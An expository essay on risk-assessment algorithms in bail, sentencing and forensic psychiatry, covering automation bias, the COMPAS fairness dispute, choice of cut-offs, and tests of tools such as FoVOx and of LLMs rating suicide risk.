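Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing for some non-violent offences, with the aim of keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Part of the reason was that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because of their age.

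Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less mature and so less to blame. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still think the younger one deserves less punishment. Stevenson and Doleac think this is probably why judges were lenient with young defendants, and they warn that studies of judges' mistakes may have counted such moral choices as failures of prediction. The leniency would still be an error if a sentence should depend only on the risk of reoffending, since young people reoffend more often and their crimes harm victims just as much.

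The moral explanation fits sentencing better than bail. At sentencing, the law usually lets a judge consider how blameworthy the offender is. A bail judge is supposed to ask whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, and the defendant's maturity matters mainly as evidence about that. According to the scoring rule in Imai's slides, the PSA adds 2 points to the new-arrest scale for anyone aged 22 or younger, as many as it adds for a previous sentence of incarceration. A bail judge who ignores those points because the defendant is "just a kid" needs a different justification from a sentencing judge who does the same.

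A court could find out why judges are lenient with young defendants by asking them to estimate the risk before they choose the sentence. Judges who rate young defendants as high risk and still sentence them lightly are making a moral choice. If they rate them as low risk, they are mistaken about the facts, and feedback could correct them. The same judge could both underestimate the risk and favor leniency on moral grounds. The moral choice would still need to be defended publicly as a policy, since a young defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on whether his judge holds this view.

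### When officials hardly ever disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The usual examples come from Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, and the government has said they accept it about 95% of the time. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess risks such as violent reoffending, and the figure usually cited is that they change only about 3% of its ratings.

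Both figures are several years old. Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025, and officers may use it differently.

Accepting a wrong rating can have terrible consequences. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. An officer who relies on a low rating alone will sometimes be disastrously wrong. But the number of killings in this group isn't enough to show that the system sorts women badly. If most women who report violence get a low rating, many of the killings will be in that group even if each woman in it faces a much smaller risk than a woman rated high.

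A 95% acceptance rate is also not enough to establish automation bias. If officers working without VioGén would choose the same level in 93% of cases, seeing its rating changed very little. If they would have agreed in only 70%, they must be giving up their own view in many cases. The Dane County trial made this comparison for one court, where agreement was 70% without the score and 75.5% with it. There is no such baseline for the Spanish figures or for the 78% of Dutch probation ratings that matched the faulty OxRec.

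US immigration detention is a clearer case of deference. Officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release and recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and their supervisors then became more likely to overrule decisions to release. The people being assessed had not become more dangerous, so most of the change in decisions came from the tool. Officers may have read the new recommendations as orders from above, in which case their deference was obedience as much as automation bias.

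People sometimes notice when a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare tool malfunctioned and showed some incorrect risk scores to the staff who screen calls about possible abuse. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could check the score against information from the call itself. An officer who only copies facts from a file into the software is much less likely to notice an error.

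### Whether people and machines do better together

Most of these systems are built in the hope that a person with a score will do better than either alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, from many fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combinations tended to fall short in this way when making decisions, while the results for creating content, such as text, were more favourable. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

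A plausible reason for this last difference is that to improve on an algorithm, a person has to know when to rely on it. Someone who is good at a task can often see that a suggestion is wrong, but someone who is worse at it than the algorithm will tend to reject good suggestions and accept bad ones, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did when they overrode the algorithm.

Few of the experiments resemble a parole hearing. Many used online volunteers and short tasks with clear right answers, none of which applies when a judge weighs mercy against risk. The averages also hide large differences between studies. But studies of real courts give no reason to expect much better results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed those studies in 2026, conclude that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

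### Which ways of sharing the decision the evidence favours

The most common arrangement is to give judges a score and let them decide whether and how to use it. The evidence for this is poor. In Dane County it changed some decisions without detectable benefit, and in Kentucky the effect faded. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell whether a judge is adding knowledge, applying a moral view or being inconsistent.

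The evidence better supports limiting overrides in one direction. To stop jailing low-risk people, a court can make their release automatic, as Kentucky did for some minor charges, or require a written reason for refusing it. Without such a rule in Utah, judges who saw the PSA released barely more than a quarter of the people it recommended for release. Detention should not be automatic, because the person would lose his liberty and may be able to rebut the recommendation. This asymmetry rests partly on a view about which error is worse. For domestic violence, where a false negative can mean a death, Spain has reasonably chosen the opposite asymmetry and lets officers raise the rating but not lower it.

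A court could instead leave discretion to the judges who use it well, but finding them would be difficult. The option is attractive because Angelova and colleagues found that a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm. A court would need the outcomes of about 200 overrides to distinguish a judge who is right in 60% of them from one who is right in half. Only overrides in favour of release would count towards that total, because of selective labels. For many judges, it would take years to collect enough cases, and the algorithm might have changed by then.

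Recording the judge's view before showing the score is cheaper and would help with most of these problems, even if some judges then stuck to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did. A court could learn how often its judges defer to the score, which the Spanish figures do not show. It could also learn whether judges spare young defendants because they misjudge the risk or because they think youth deserves leniency.

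A better trial would compare these arrangements directly. A state could randomly assign cases to judges who see no score, judges who see the score at the start, judges who see it only after recording their own view, and judges who must give a reason for refusing a recommended release. The trial should include many judges, so that the result does not depend on one person's skill, and count unnecessary detention as well as new arrests.

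The trial would also need outcome data for people whom judges detain against the tool's advice. It could get this by releasing some of them at random. Nobody would be detained who would otherwise have gone free, but the public would bear some added risk, so the court might limit this to less serious charges. If the people released this way reoffended much more often than others with the same scores, the judges had noticed a real risk that the tool missed, and their overrides would deserve more weight. If they reoffended at about the same rate, the judges had no good risk-based reason to keep them in jail.

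## The value choices inside a risk score

Judges sometimes depart from a score for moral reasons, as they seem to when they spare young defendants, but the score itself already contains moral choices. Designers and officials have decided which outcome to predict, which facts about a person may count, where "high risk" begins, and how many people it is acceptable to detain needlessly to prevent one crime. A judge who treats the score as a plain fact adopts those decisions, usually without knowing what they were.

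### Which outcome to predict

Courts want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but designers have records only of the crimes that came to light. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared (roughly, solved) 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people researchers count as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend but were not caught.

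The choice to measure reoffending by arrests matters most when police catch some groups more often than others. Suppose 40% of people released in each of two districts reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first district but only a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A tool fitted to arrests could learn to rate people from the first district as twice as risky, and a check against later arrests would seem to confirm it. Ugwudike argues in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* that this happens with race, because Black people in Britain and the United States are more exposed to biased arrests.

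Designers could predict convictions instead, since a court has tested the evidence behind them. But convictions leave out cases that collapse, and they still depend on whom prosecutors charge. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) says that predicting only violent crime may reduce the distortion. But violent crime is rarer than crime overall, which tends to raise the share of false positives among the people a tool flags.

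The choice of outcome also implies a view about what the state may detain people to prevent. A tool that predicts any new arrest counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for a stabbing. Better data could make its forecasts more accurate, but could not show that a risk of shoplifting justifies keeping someone in jail.

### Which facts may count

COMPAS does not use race as an input, but race may still affect its scores because other inputs, such as criminal history, can act as proxies for it.

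Leaving a factor out can also be unfair. In Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both sexes therefore overestimates the danger from women. The developer offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Using it would have improved the forecasts but would have meant treating a man and a woman with the same record differently.

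Youth is a harder case because it raises a defendant's predicted risk while making them less blameworthy. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score. After allowing for criminal records, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 6.4 times as likely for violence.

In one example, ProPublica compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden and a friend had taken a child's bike and scooter. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, but he scored 3. Borden did not reoffend, while Prater later committed a grand theft. Two cases are weak evidence of how well a tool works overall, but many people would find the scores unjust even if they had been good forecasts, because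 Prater had done far worse things.

Poverty raises a similar problem. Ugwudike points out that common tools count unstable housing, unemployment and poor schooling as risk factors, and argues that poor defendants can therefore get higher scores than they deserve. A score could be undeserved because it overstates the risk or because it leads to unfair punishment. If homeless people do reoffend more often, a higher score may be a correct forecast but still a bad reason for a longer sentence, since being homeless does not make a burglary any worse.

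Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and the court imprisons anyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds 40%. One has a home and a job, and his risk is 25%. The other has neither, and his risk is 45%, so he goes to prison partly because he is poor. If designers remove housing and work from the formula, both men might score 35% and stay out. The court would then treat them equally, but it would underestimate the second man's risk by 10 points, and he might harm someone else while he is free.

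The same fact is much less troubling when officials use it to help someone. A probation service could give the homeless man priority for a hostel place because his housing raises his risk, and he would lose nothing. Whether a factor is acceptable therefore depends both on how well it predicts and on what happens to people with high scores.

### Where the cut-off comes from

A court that must either detain or release people needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let r be a defendant's risk of offending, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the court detains him, there is a chance of 1 − r that it has made a false positive, so the expected cost is (1 − r) × C_FP. If it releases him, the expected cost is r × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

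r × C_FN > (1 − r) × C_FP

which rearranges to

r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If detaining someone who would not offend is as bad as releasing someone who would, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50%. If releasing someone who would offend is five times as bad, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 5), or 16.7%. On average, five of every six people at that cut-off would not have offended.

Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those ratios imply cut-offs from 28% down to about 6%. Criminal trials treat the false positive as the worse error. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a cut-off of 10 / 11, or 91%. A man could be detained before trial on a 17% probability of a future offence, even though a court could not convict him on a 60% probability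 of guilt.

The formula is only as good as the costs that go into it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a longer version that also counts the value of correct decisions. The short version sets this value to zero, even though detaining a man who would have offended still takes away his freedom. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) accounts for this by giving every detention the same cost, measured in crimes prevented. If a community would detain at most five people to prevent one violent crime, each detention has a cost of 0.2 crimes, and the cut-off is 20%.

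Both versions can leave out harms that appear later. Kent and colleagues cite evidence that people held before trial are more likely to be convicted and to get harsher sentences, even after researchers allow for differences between cases. A false positive may therefore do much more harm than a few nights in a cell. Both versions also assume that detention prevents the crime, an assumption that is least certain when a court only delays a release.

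Designers can build the balance of errors into the tool. Police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from 2018 to 2021 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk. Its developers called false positives "cautious errors" and false negatives "dangerous errors", and designed the model to make more cautious errors in order to avoid dangerous ones. Officers who saw "high risk" were therefore reading a forecast that already included a policy of caution. If they then added their own caution, they would have counted the same concern twice.

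A percentage gives more information about risk than a label does. Kent and colleagues object that with a cut-off at 30, people who score 29 and 30 can get different labels although their risks are almost the same. They suggest reporting probabilities instead, but warn that untrained staff may invent their own cut-offs.

### Who should set the ratio

A developer may know how to adjust the balance of errors but has no authority to decide how much liberty should be given up to prevent a crime. Judges have authority over individual cases, but if each set this trade-off for themselves, outcomes would again depend on which judge heard the case, which fixed rules are supposed to prevent.

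A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, is better placed to set the ratio and defend it in public. The legislature may already have set it without using numbers. A statute that allows detention only of people who will probably offend sets the cut-off at 50% or more, which implies that a needless detention is at least as bad as a missed offence. Officials who detain people under that statute at a risk of 20% have replaced the legislature's ratio with their own.

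How many false positives are acceptable depends on the decision. Kent and colleagues say that many may be acceptable when a tool is used to offer protection to people at risk of domestic abuse, but not when it is used to keep suspects in custody. They want developers to report a tool's accuracy at every possible cut-off, so that each agency can choose its own cut-off.

Politicians will tend to set the cut-off too low, because mistaken releases make the news while needless detentions stay hidden. Publishing the cut-off with the number of needless detentions it is expected to cause would be a partial remedy.

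A state that publishes its ratio could also use it to make leniency toward young defendants explicit. Suppose the state counts a false negative as five times as bad as needlessly detaining an adult, and needlessly detaining a 19-year-old as twice as bad as needlessly detaining an older defendant. The cut-off for detaining the 19-year-old becomes 2 / (2 + 5), or 28.6%, instead of 16.7%. The forecast can then use age and stay accurate, while every young defendant gets the same leniency. This works better for bail than for punishment, because someone who thinks a young offender deserves less punishment will not accept that a high enough risk cancels the reduction.

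### COMPAS and race

In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County and matched them to later arrests. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" and got these results for defendants with at least two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
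| False positive rate: higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Counting only high scores raised the ratio to about three to one.

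Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the accusation. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company said that the reporters had ignored the different rates of reoffending in the two groups, and that COMPAS was equally accurate for both. Northpointe had a commercial interest in defending COMPAS, but the last row of the table supports its claim of equal accuracy. Defendants rated higher-risk were arrested again about equally often, whatever their race.

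Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova showed why the figures conflict. Her identity links four quantities:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the percentage of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the percentage of reoffenders whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the percentage of flagged people who reoffend, and the base rate (p) is the percentage of the whole group who reoffend.

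Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, so the tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 17%. The false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

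The identity applies to human judgment as well as software. A judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe also has a PPV and an FNR, and with the same values she would produce the same 40% and 17%. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result, that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The score must be calibrated in both groups, have the same average in both groups among people who reoffend, and have the same average in both groups among people who do not. They note that this result also applies to human decision-makers. Replacing COMPAS with judges would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure, since few judges record a rating for every defendant.

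The arithmetic does not establish which measure of fairness matters. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines organisers of a caving trip who must exclude people over six feet tall but can measure only stride length. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women. Because more men are tall, the organisers will wrongly exclude a larger share of eligible men than of eligible women, even though they apply the same standard to everyone. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

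In Broward County, equal false positive rates would likewise require a court to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. The alternative is to keep the PPV equal and let the tool miss more reoffenders, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then miss around 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She thinks letting the rating mean something slightly different for each group may sometimes be the better compromise.

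Long's argument is convincing about caving, where a tape measure could later show everyone's true height, but courts have only arrest records. If police are quicker to arrest Black offenders, a score that is equally calibrated to arrests will overstate the risk of crime for Black defendants, and the equal percentages in the last row of the table would hide this. Long recognises that COMPAS measures rearrest and does not claim that courts use it fairly. An unequal false positive rate is best treated as a reason to examine the outcome data and the cut-off, not as proof of bias by itself.

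How much the gap in false positive rates hurts people also depends on the penalty. Chouldechova shows that if a court gives one penalty to everyone rated higher risk and a lighter one to everyone else, the average racial gap in penalties among people who do not reoffend equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With 12 months in jail for higher risk and none for low risk, the Broward County rates would keep Black defendants who do not reoffend in jail an average of about 2.6 months longer than white defendants who do not reoffend. If the harsher penalty were one month, the gap would be about a week. A court can therefore reduce the gap in penalties by making the consequences of a high score milder, without setting different cut-offs by race.

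### When a machine would be good enough to replace a judge

Whether a tool is better than a judge depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on how many errors each makes. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a judge makes 100 false positives and 50 false negatives, while a tool makes 120 and 40. The tool makes more errors, 160 to the judge's 150, but it is still the better choice for anyone who thinks a false negative is more than twice as bad as a false positive.

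Some philosophers of punishment conclude that no test of this kind can work without a theory of just punishment. To weigh the errors, a court would have to know how bad it is to imprison someone for an unnecessary extra year. Under many theories, each crime has a maximum fair sentence, so the answer depends on whether the extra year takes the sentence past that maximum, but few of these theories specify the maximum in months.

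The problem is worse for software that recommends sentences. Requiring it to match judges' sentences assumes that judges are always right. If a biased judge gives an offender eight months when six would be just, software that recommends six has made a better choice, even though it doesn't match hers. One could instead compare its recommendations with the best theory of punishment, but philosophers disagree about which theory that is, and most versions require only that worse crimes get longer sentences. Even if the software only advises judges, a court that wants to know whether it has improved their sentences still has to decide which sentences are better.

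Accuracy is not enough, as this argument holds, but some comparisons are still possible. A tool that made 80 false positives and 45 false negatives would be better than a judge who made 100 and 50, whatever relative weight we gave the two kinds of error, provided that the tool's errors were no more severe and did not fall more heavily on one group. When neither method makes fewer errors of both kinds, researchers can report the relative weight at which the answer changes, as they did for the PSA in Dane County, and leave the public to debate what that weight should be. People can also recognise some injustices without a complete theory of justice. If two offenders with matching crimes and records get sentences of two months and ten months, something has gone wrong, whichever sentence was correct.

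The lack of a theory is not an argument for keeping judges either. They choose numbers of months every day without one.

### Whether prediction should decide liberty at all

A more basic objection is that the state should not take away a person's freedom because of a forecast, whoever makes it. Kent and colleagues describe a 2020 campaign by more than 2,000 scholars to get the publisher Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. Ugwudike notes that some critics want to abolish risk algorithms, while others would regulate them. She warns that a high score can lead to a prison sentence that punishes a defendant for a future crime.

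The objection would remain even if forecasts improved greatly. A man with a 45% risk has not committed the predicted offence and may still decide not to. If the court detains him, he loses the chance to prove the forecast wrong. The same is true when the forecast is a judge's hunch, so the objection does not support replacing algorithms with human intuition.

Kent and colleagues reply that criminal justice cannot do without risk assessment, and that critics of algorithms often forget that the alternative is unassisted human judgment. If a court bans risk scores but still lets judges set bail, they will set it higher for people who seem dangerous. The judges are still predicting risk, but nobody has written their predictions down, so nobody can check how often they are wrong or whether they are harsher on one group. Their group included police staff and Seena Fazel, a developer of OxRec, but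 it used only tools in which no member had a stake as case studies.

Their reply answers critics who would ban the tools but keep the decisions, though it is weaker against those who would abolish the decisions too. A state could release everyone charged with minor offences, set sentences by the crime alone and let prisoners out on a fixed date. Its officials would then not need to forecast what any individual will do.

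A state that did without prediction would sometimes have to release a prisoner who has told staff whom he plans to attack. Most people would want an exception for him, and someone would then have to judge how likely he is to carry out the threat. Doing without prediction is therefore realistic for shoplifting charges and short sentences, where a mistaken release usually does little harm, but much less realistic when there is a credible threat to someone's life.

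## Clinical decisions on discharge, suicide risk and treatment

A forensic hospital has to forecast risk because somebody must decide when each patient can safely leave. Unlike a sentencing court, its staff can also work to reduce that risk. The psychiatrist who estimates a patient's risk may also treat him and will see him again, and she has a duty to care for him as well as to protect the public. If she finds that he becomes dangerous when he stops taking his medication, she can help him stay on it and then reassess him.

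A ranking of patients by risk can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. Suppose patient A has a 30% risk of violence, mostly because of his age and record, and treatment would lower it to 28%. Patient B has a 15% risk, mostly because of untreated psychosis, and treatment would lower it to 5%. A risk score ranks A higher, but giving the only treatment place to B would reduce expected violence five times as much as giving it to A.

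In *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race* (2021), Hogan, Davidge and Corabian argue that the purpose of violence risk assessment is to manage risk. They cite research on offenders in which identifying high-risk people, however accurately, did little to reduce offending, while treating the causes of offending reduced it substantially. More intervention can also increase reoffending, as when people are detained for longer or low-risk people are housed with high-risk ones. This is a reason for caution about the LLMs in Farber's pilot, which recommended intensive treatment and monitoring more often than the criminologists did.

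### Violence after discharge

For *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of how well tools predicted violence or crime by people who had left forensic hospitals. The studies covered 36 tools and 10,460 people, 88% of them men. The researchers pooled the results only for tools that independent teams had tested at least three times on 100 or more patients. Four tools qualified for violent reoffending:

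| Tool | Number of tests | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical factors of the HCR-20 alone | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The ten historical factors alone predicted about as well as the whole HCR-20. Treatment can hardly change most of these factors, which means that much of the information that helps rank patients by risk gives little guidance on how to treat them.

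Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies (98%) at high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical analysis. A study gets that rating if it falls short in even one of four areas, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all the results are badly wrong. A more practical problem is that only nine studies reported how many people a tool wrongly flagged or missed, and only one reported calibration, so a psychiatrist often has little more than a ranking to go on. There were too few suitable studies of the current version of the HCR-20 to pool.

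The best recent test is of FoVOx, an online tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending after discharge from 12 routinely recorded items, such as age and previous violent crime. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), Sivak, Forsman and colleagues applied the original formula to 767 Swedish patients discharged from forensic care between 2014 and 2023, with discharge defined as the end of all compulsory care, including outpatient care. The AUC was 0.69 for violent reoffending within 12 months and 0.71 within 24 months, down from 0.77 in the data used to build the tool.

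The tool was fairly well calibrated, though it somewhat overestimated the highest risks at 12 months and slightly underestimated risk at 24 months. Most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, and few had one above 20%.

The errors depend heavily on the cut-off. Ogonah and colleagues put the rate of violent reconviction at about 12% within two years of discharge. If FoVOx performed as it did in Sweden at 24 months, the results for 1,000 patients with that rate would be roughly:

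| Cut-off | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk | 108 | 572 | 12 |
| 20% risk | 26 | 62 | 94 |

Ogonah and colleagues say that a tool should inform decisions about length of stay only if tests show high sensitivity, meaning that it misses few people who become violent. It should inform discharge planning and resource allocation only if tests show high specificity, meaning that it wrongly flags few people. FoVOx has high sensitivity at the lower cut-off and high specificity at the higher one, but it does not have both at either cut-off.

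Sivak and colleagues intend the tool to supplement clinical judgment. Like Kent and colleagues, they prefer percentages to labels and would leave clinicians and courts to weigh how severe the harm might be, how soon it might happen and what the patient needs. This is sensible, but the study did not test whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the percentage. Clinicians who adjust an actuarial score can make its forecasts less accurate, as they tended to in the data on sexual offending.

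The study also introduced an updated version, FoVOx2, with an AUC of 0.77. The researchers calculated that figure from the same 906 patients whose data they used to build FoVOx2, so it may fall on new patients, as the original version's AUC did. One of the new factors is treatment with clozapine, an antipsychotic. Patients taking it at discharge reoffended violently at a rate about 70% lower than otherwise similar patients. Prescribing clozapine may not lower a patient's risk by that much, because the drug requires regular blood tests and the patients who stay on it may be those who cooperate with treatment anyway.

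Seena Fazel, who helped develop both FoVOx and OxRec, co-wrote the Swedish study and the 2023 review, which urged hospitals to consider tools with better evidence. The data may well be sound, but a hospital should look for a test by an independent team before relying on FoVOx.

### Suicide risk

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment, mainly because the scales predict poorly and a low score can keep someone from getting help. Staff should instead assess each person's needs and how to keep that person safe.

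Suicide is especially hard to predict because it is rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 people who come to hospital after harming themselves die by suicide within a year. A scale that flags 80% of them and 30% of everyone else would flag 4 people who will die and about 299 who will not. If only flagged patients got treatment, nearly 700 people would go home without it, including one who will die and many others in serious distress.

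Offering therapy to someone who would have survived without it does little harm, so there is much less reason to ration therapy by score than to limit detention. Using the same scale to hold people in hospital against their will is harder to justify, since nearly 99% of those flagged would not have died.

LLMs might read what a person says more closely than a scale can. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) tested this on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. The researchers, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, include the psychologist Farber credits with the idea behind his proposal. Four trained counsellors rated each transcript on 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan and earlier attempts. The total score put each person at low, moderate, high or very high risk, with 25 people at each level. Mixtral-8x7B,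 an open LLM released in 2023, rated every factor 30 times under each of nine combinations of prompt style and temperature.

With a plain question and a temperature of zero, the model was perfectly consistent about who was at high or very high risk, with an agreement score of 1.00. The counsellors scored 0.63 on high risk and 0.76 on very high risk. But the model identified only 6% of the people whom the counsellors had placed at very high risk, and detected only 4% of suicide plans.

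The wording of the request had a large effect. With the plain question, the model gave a low rating to 51% of the people the counsellors placed above low risk. Adding examples of positive and negative answers reduced that figure to 8%, and the model identified 31% of those at very high risk. A crisis service that checked only whether the model repeated its own answers could easily have chosen the more dangerous wording.

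In some cases the model's output was also contradictory. For one person, it included a note that they had confirmed having a suicide plan, followed by the conclusion that there was "no explicit expression of current suicidal ideation".

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* concludes that LLMs should be limited to initial screening. The results with the better wording give this some support, because the model rarely rated a higher-risk person as low risk. But the study compared the model's ratings with counsellors' opinions, and the researchers did not know who later attempted suicide. Even a model that matched the counsellors perfectly would only fill in the kind of scale that NICE tells staff not to use for prediction. The sample also included no boys or men. Newer models may do much better.

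Research from 2026 gives more reason to think LLMs can detect risk, but it does not settle whether their ratings are accurate enough to act on. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) reports that LLMs can detect signs of suicide risk, partner violence and substance misuse, but that their judgments of severity still need careful calibration. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026) notes that many studies use old records and combine suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour into one category. A model that recognises suicidal thoughts well could therefore seem good at predicting attempts. For now, using an LLM to bring worrying messages to a counsellor's attention sooner is easier to justify than using one to decide who needs no help.

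### Whether a tool does more good than harm

Two proposals from 2026 would judge LLM aids in forensic work by their net benefit, a measure that counts the harm of false positives against the value of true ones:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of people the tool correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, n is everyone assessed, and t is the risk at which staff would act. The fraction t / (1 − t) is how bad a false positive is compared with missing someone. Acting at a 20% risk implies that a false positive is a quarter as bad as a miss (0.2 / 0.8), by the same reasoning as the cut-off for detention. A useful tool must have a higher net benefit than flagging everyone and than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

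In the FoVOx example, the tool's net benefit at a cut-off of 20% is about 11 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to correctly flagging 11 people with no false positives. Flagging everyone would give −100, so the tool is clearly better. At a cut-off of 5%, the tool's net benefit is about 78 per 1,000, compared with 74 for flagging everyone. If the follow-up is cheap and harmless enough to justify acting at a 5% risk, a hospital would lose very little by offering it to every patient.

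LLMs can fail this test even when their forecasts look reasonable. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality*, a study of heart attack patients, compared the LLMs Qwen-2 and Llama-3 with a neural network built for the task. At a cut-off of 15%, the neural network's net benefit was 13.2 per 1,000 higher than that of treating everyone as high risk. The LLMs' net benefit was less than 1 per 1,000 higher.

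*The Contextual Imperative* (2026) applies net benefit to forensic LLMs and warns of a "prevalence trap". It calculates that where only 5% of people become violent, fewer than 30% of those flagged will be violent, even if the model performs well. The paper considers such models ethically unsuitable for decisions about custody. Its "Moral Equilibrium" is the point where the harm of needless detention equals the benefit of preventing violence. Like any cut-off, this point depends on a value judgment.

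In *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (2026), Abreu Filho proposes tracing each claim in an LLM's work to the case file and scoring the work from 0 to 1 before anyone relies on it. The score would reflect where the claims came from, whether other evidence supports them, how the work handles contradictions and how much of the file it covers. This check is a useful addition to net benefit, which measures results across many cases and cannot show whether a particular patient's report contains an unsupported claim. However, the demonstrations are illustrative, so the method still needs a trial in a working clinic.

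Net benefit also assumes that correctly flagging someone does some good. In a clinic, that requires a treatment that works. If flagged patients only join a waiting list, the actual benefit may be close to zero, however good the forecast.

### Whether AI raises a new ethical problem

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists debated this question in the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law*. Cockerill (2020) began the exchange with *Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment*, which imagines Kyle, a 19-year-old horror fan with a history of depression. After watching *The Silence of the Lambs*, Kyle looks up cannibalism online. An algorithm that monitors his searches and smart watch data flags him as an imminent danger. In one version, he spends 30 days in a psychiatric hospital, insisting that he never meant to hurt anyone. In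 another, the algorithm puts his risk of violence within a week at 97%, a human reviewer overrules it, and Kyle murders a 12-year-old neighbour. Cockerill suggests that people who have a good enough algorithm may have a duty to use it, or at least to pass on its warnings.

The example assumes extraordinary accuracy. Suppose 100 people in a population of ten million will commit such an act in a given week, and the algorithm flags all of them. For 97% of its warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag only about three of the other 9,999,900 people. The tools tested on discharged patients are far less accurate, so a reviewer who questions one of their warnings has much stronger grounds than Kyle's reviewer.

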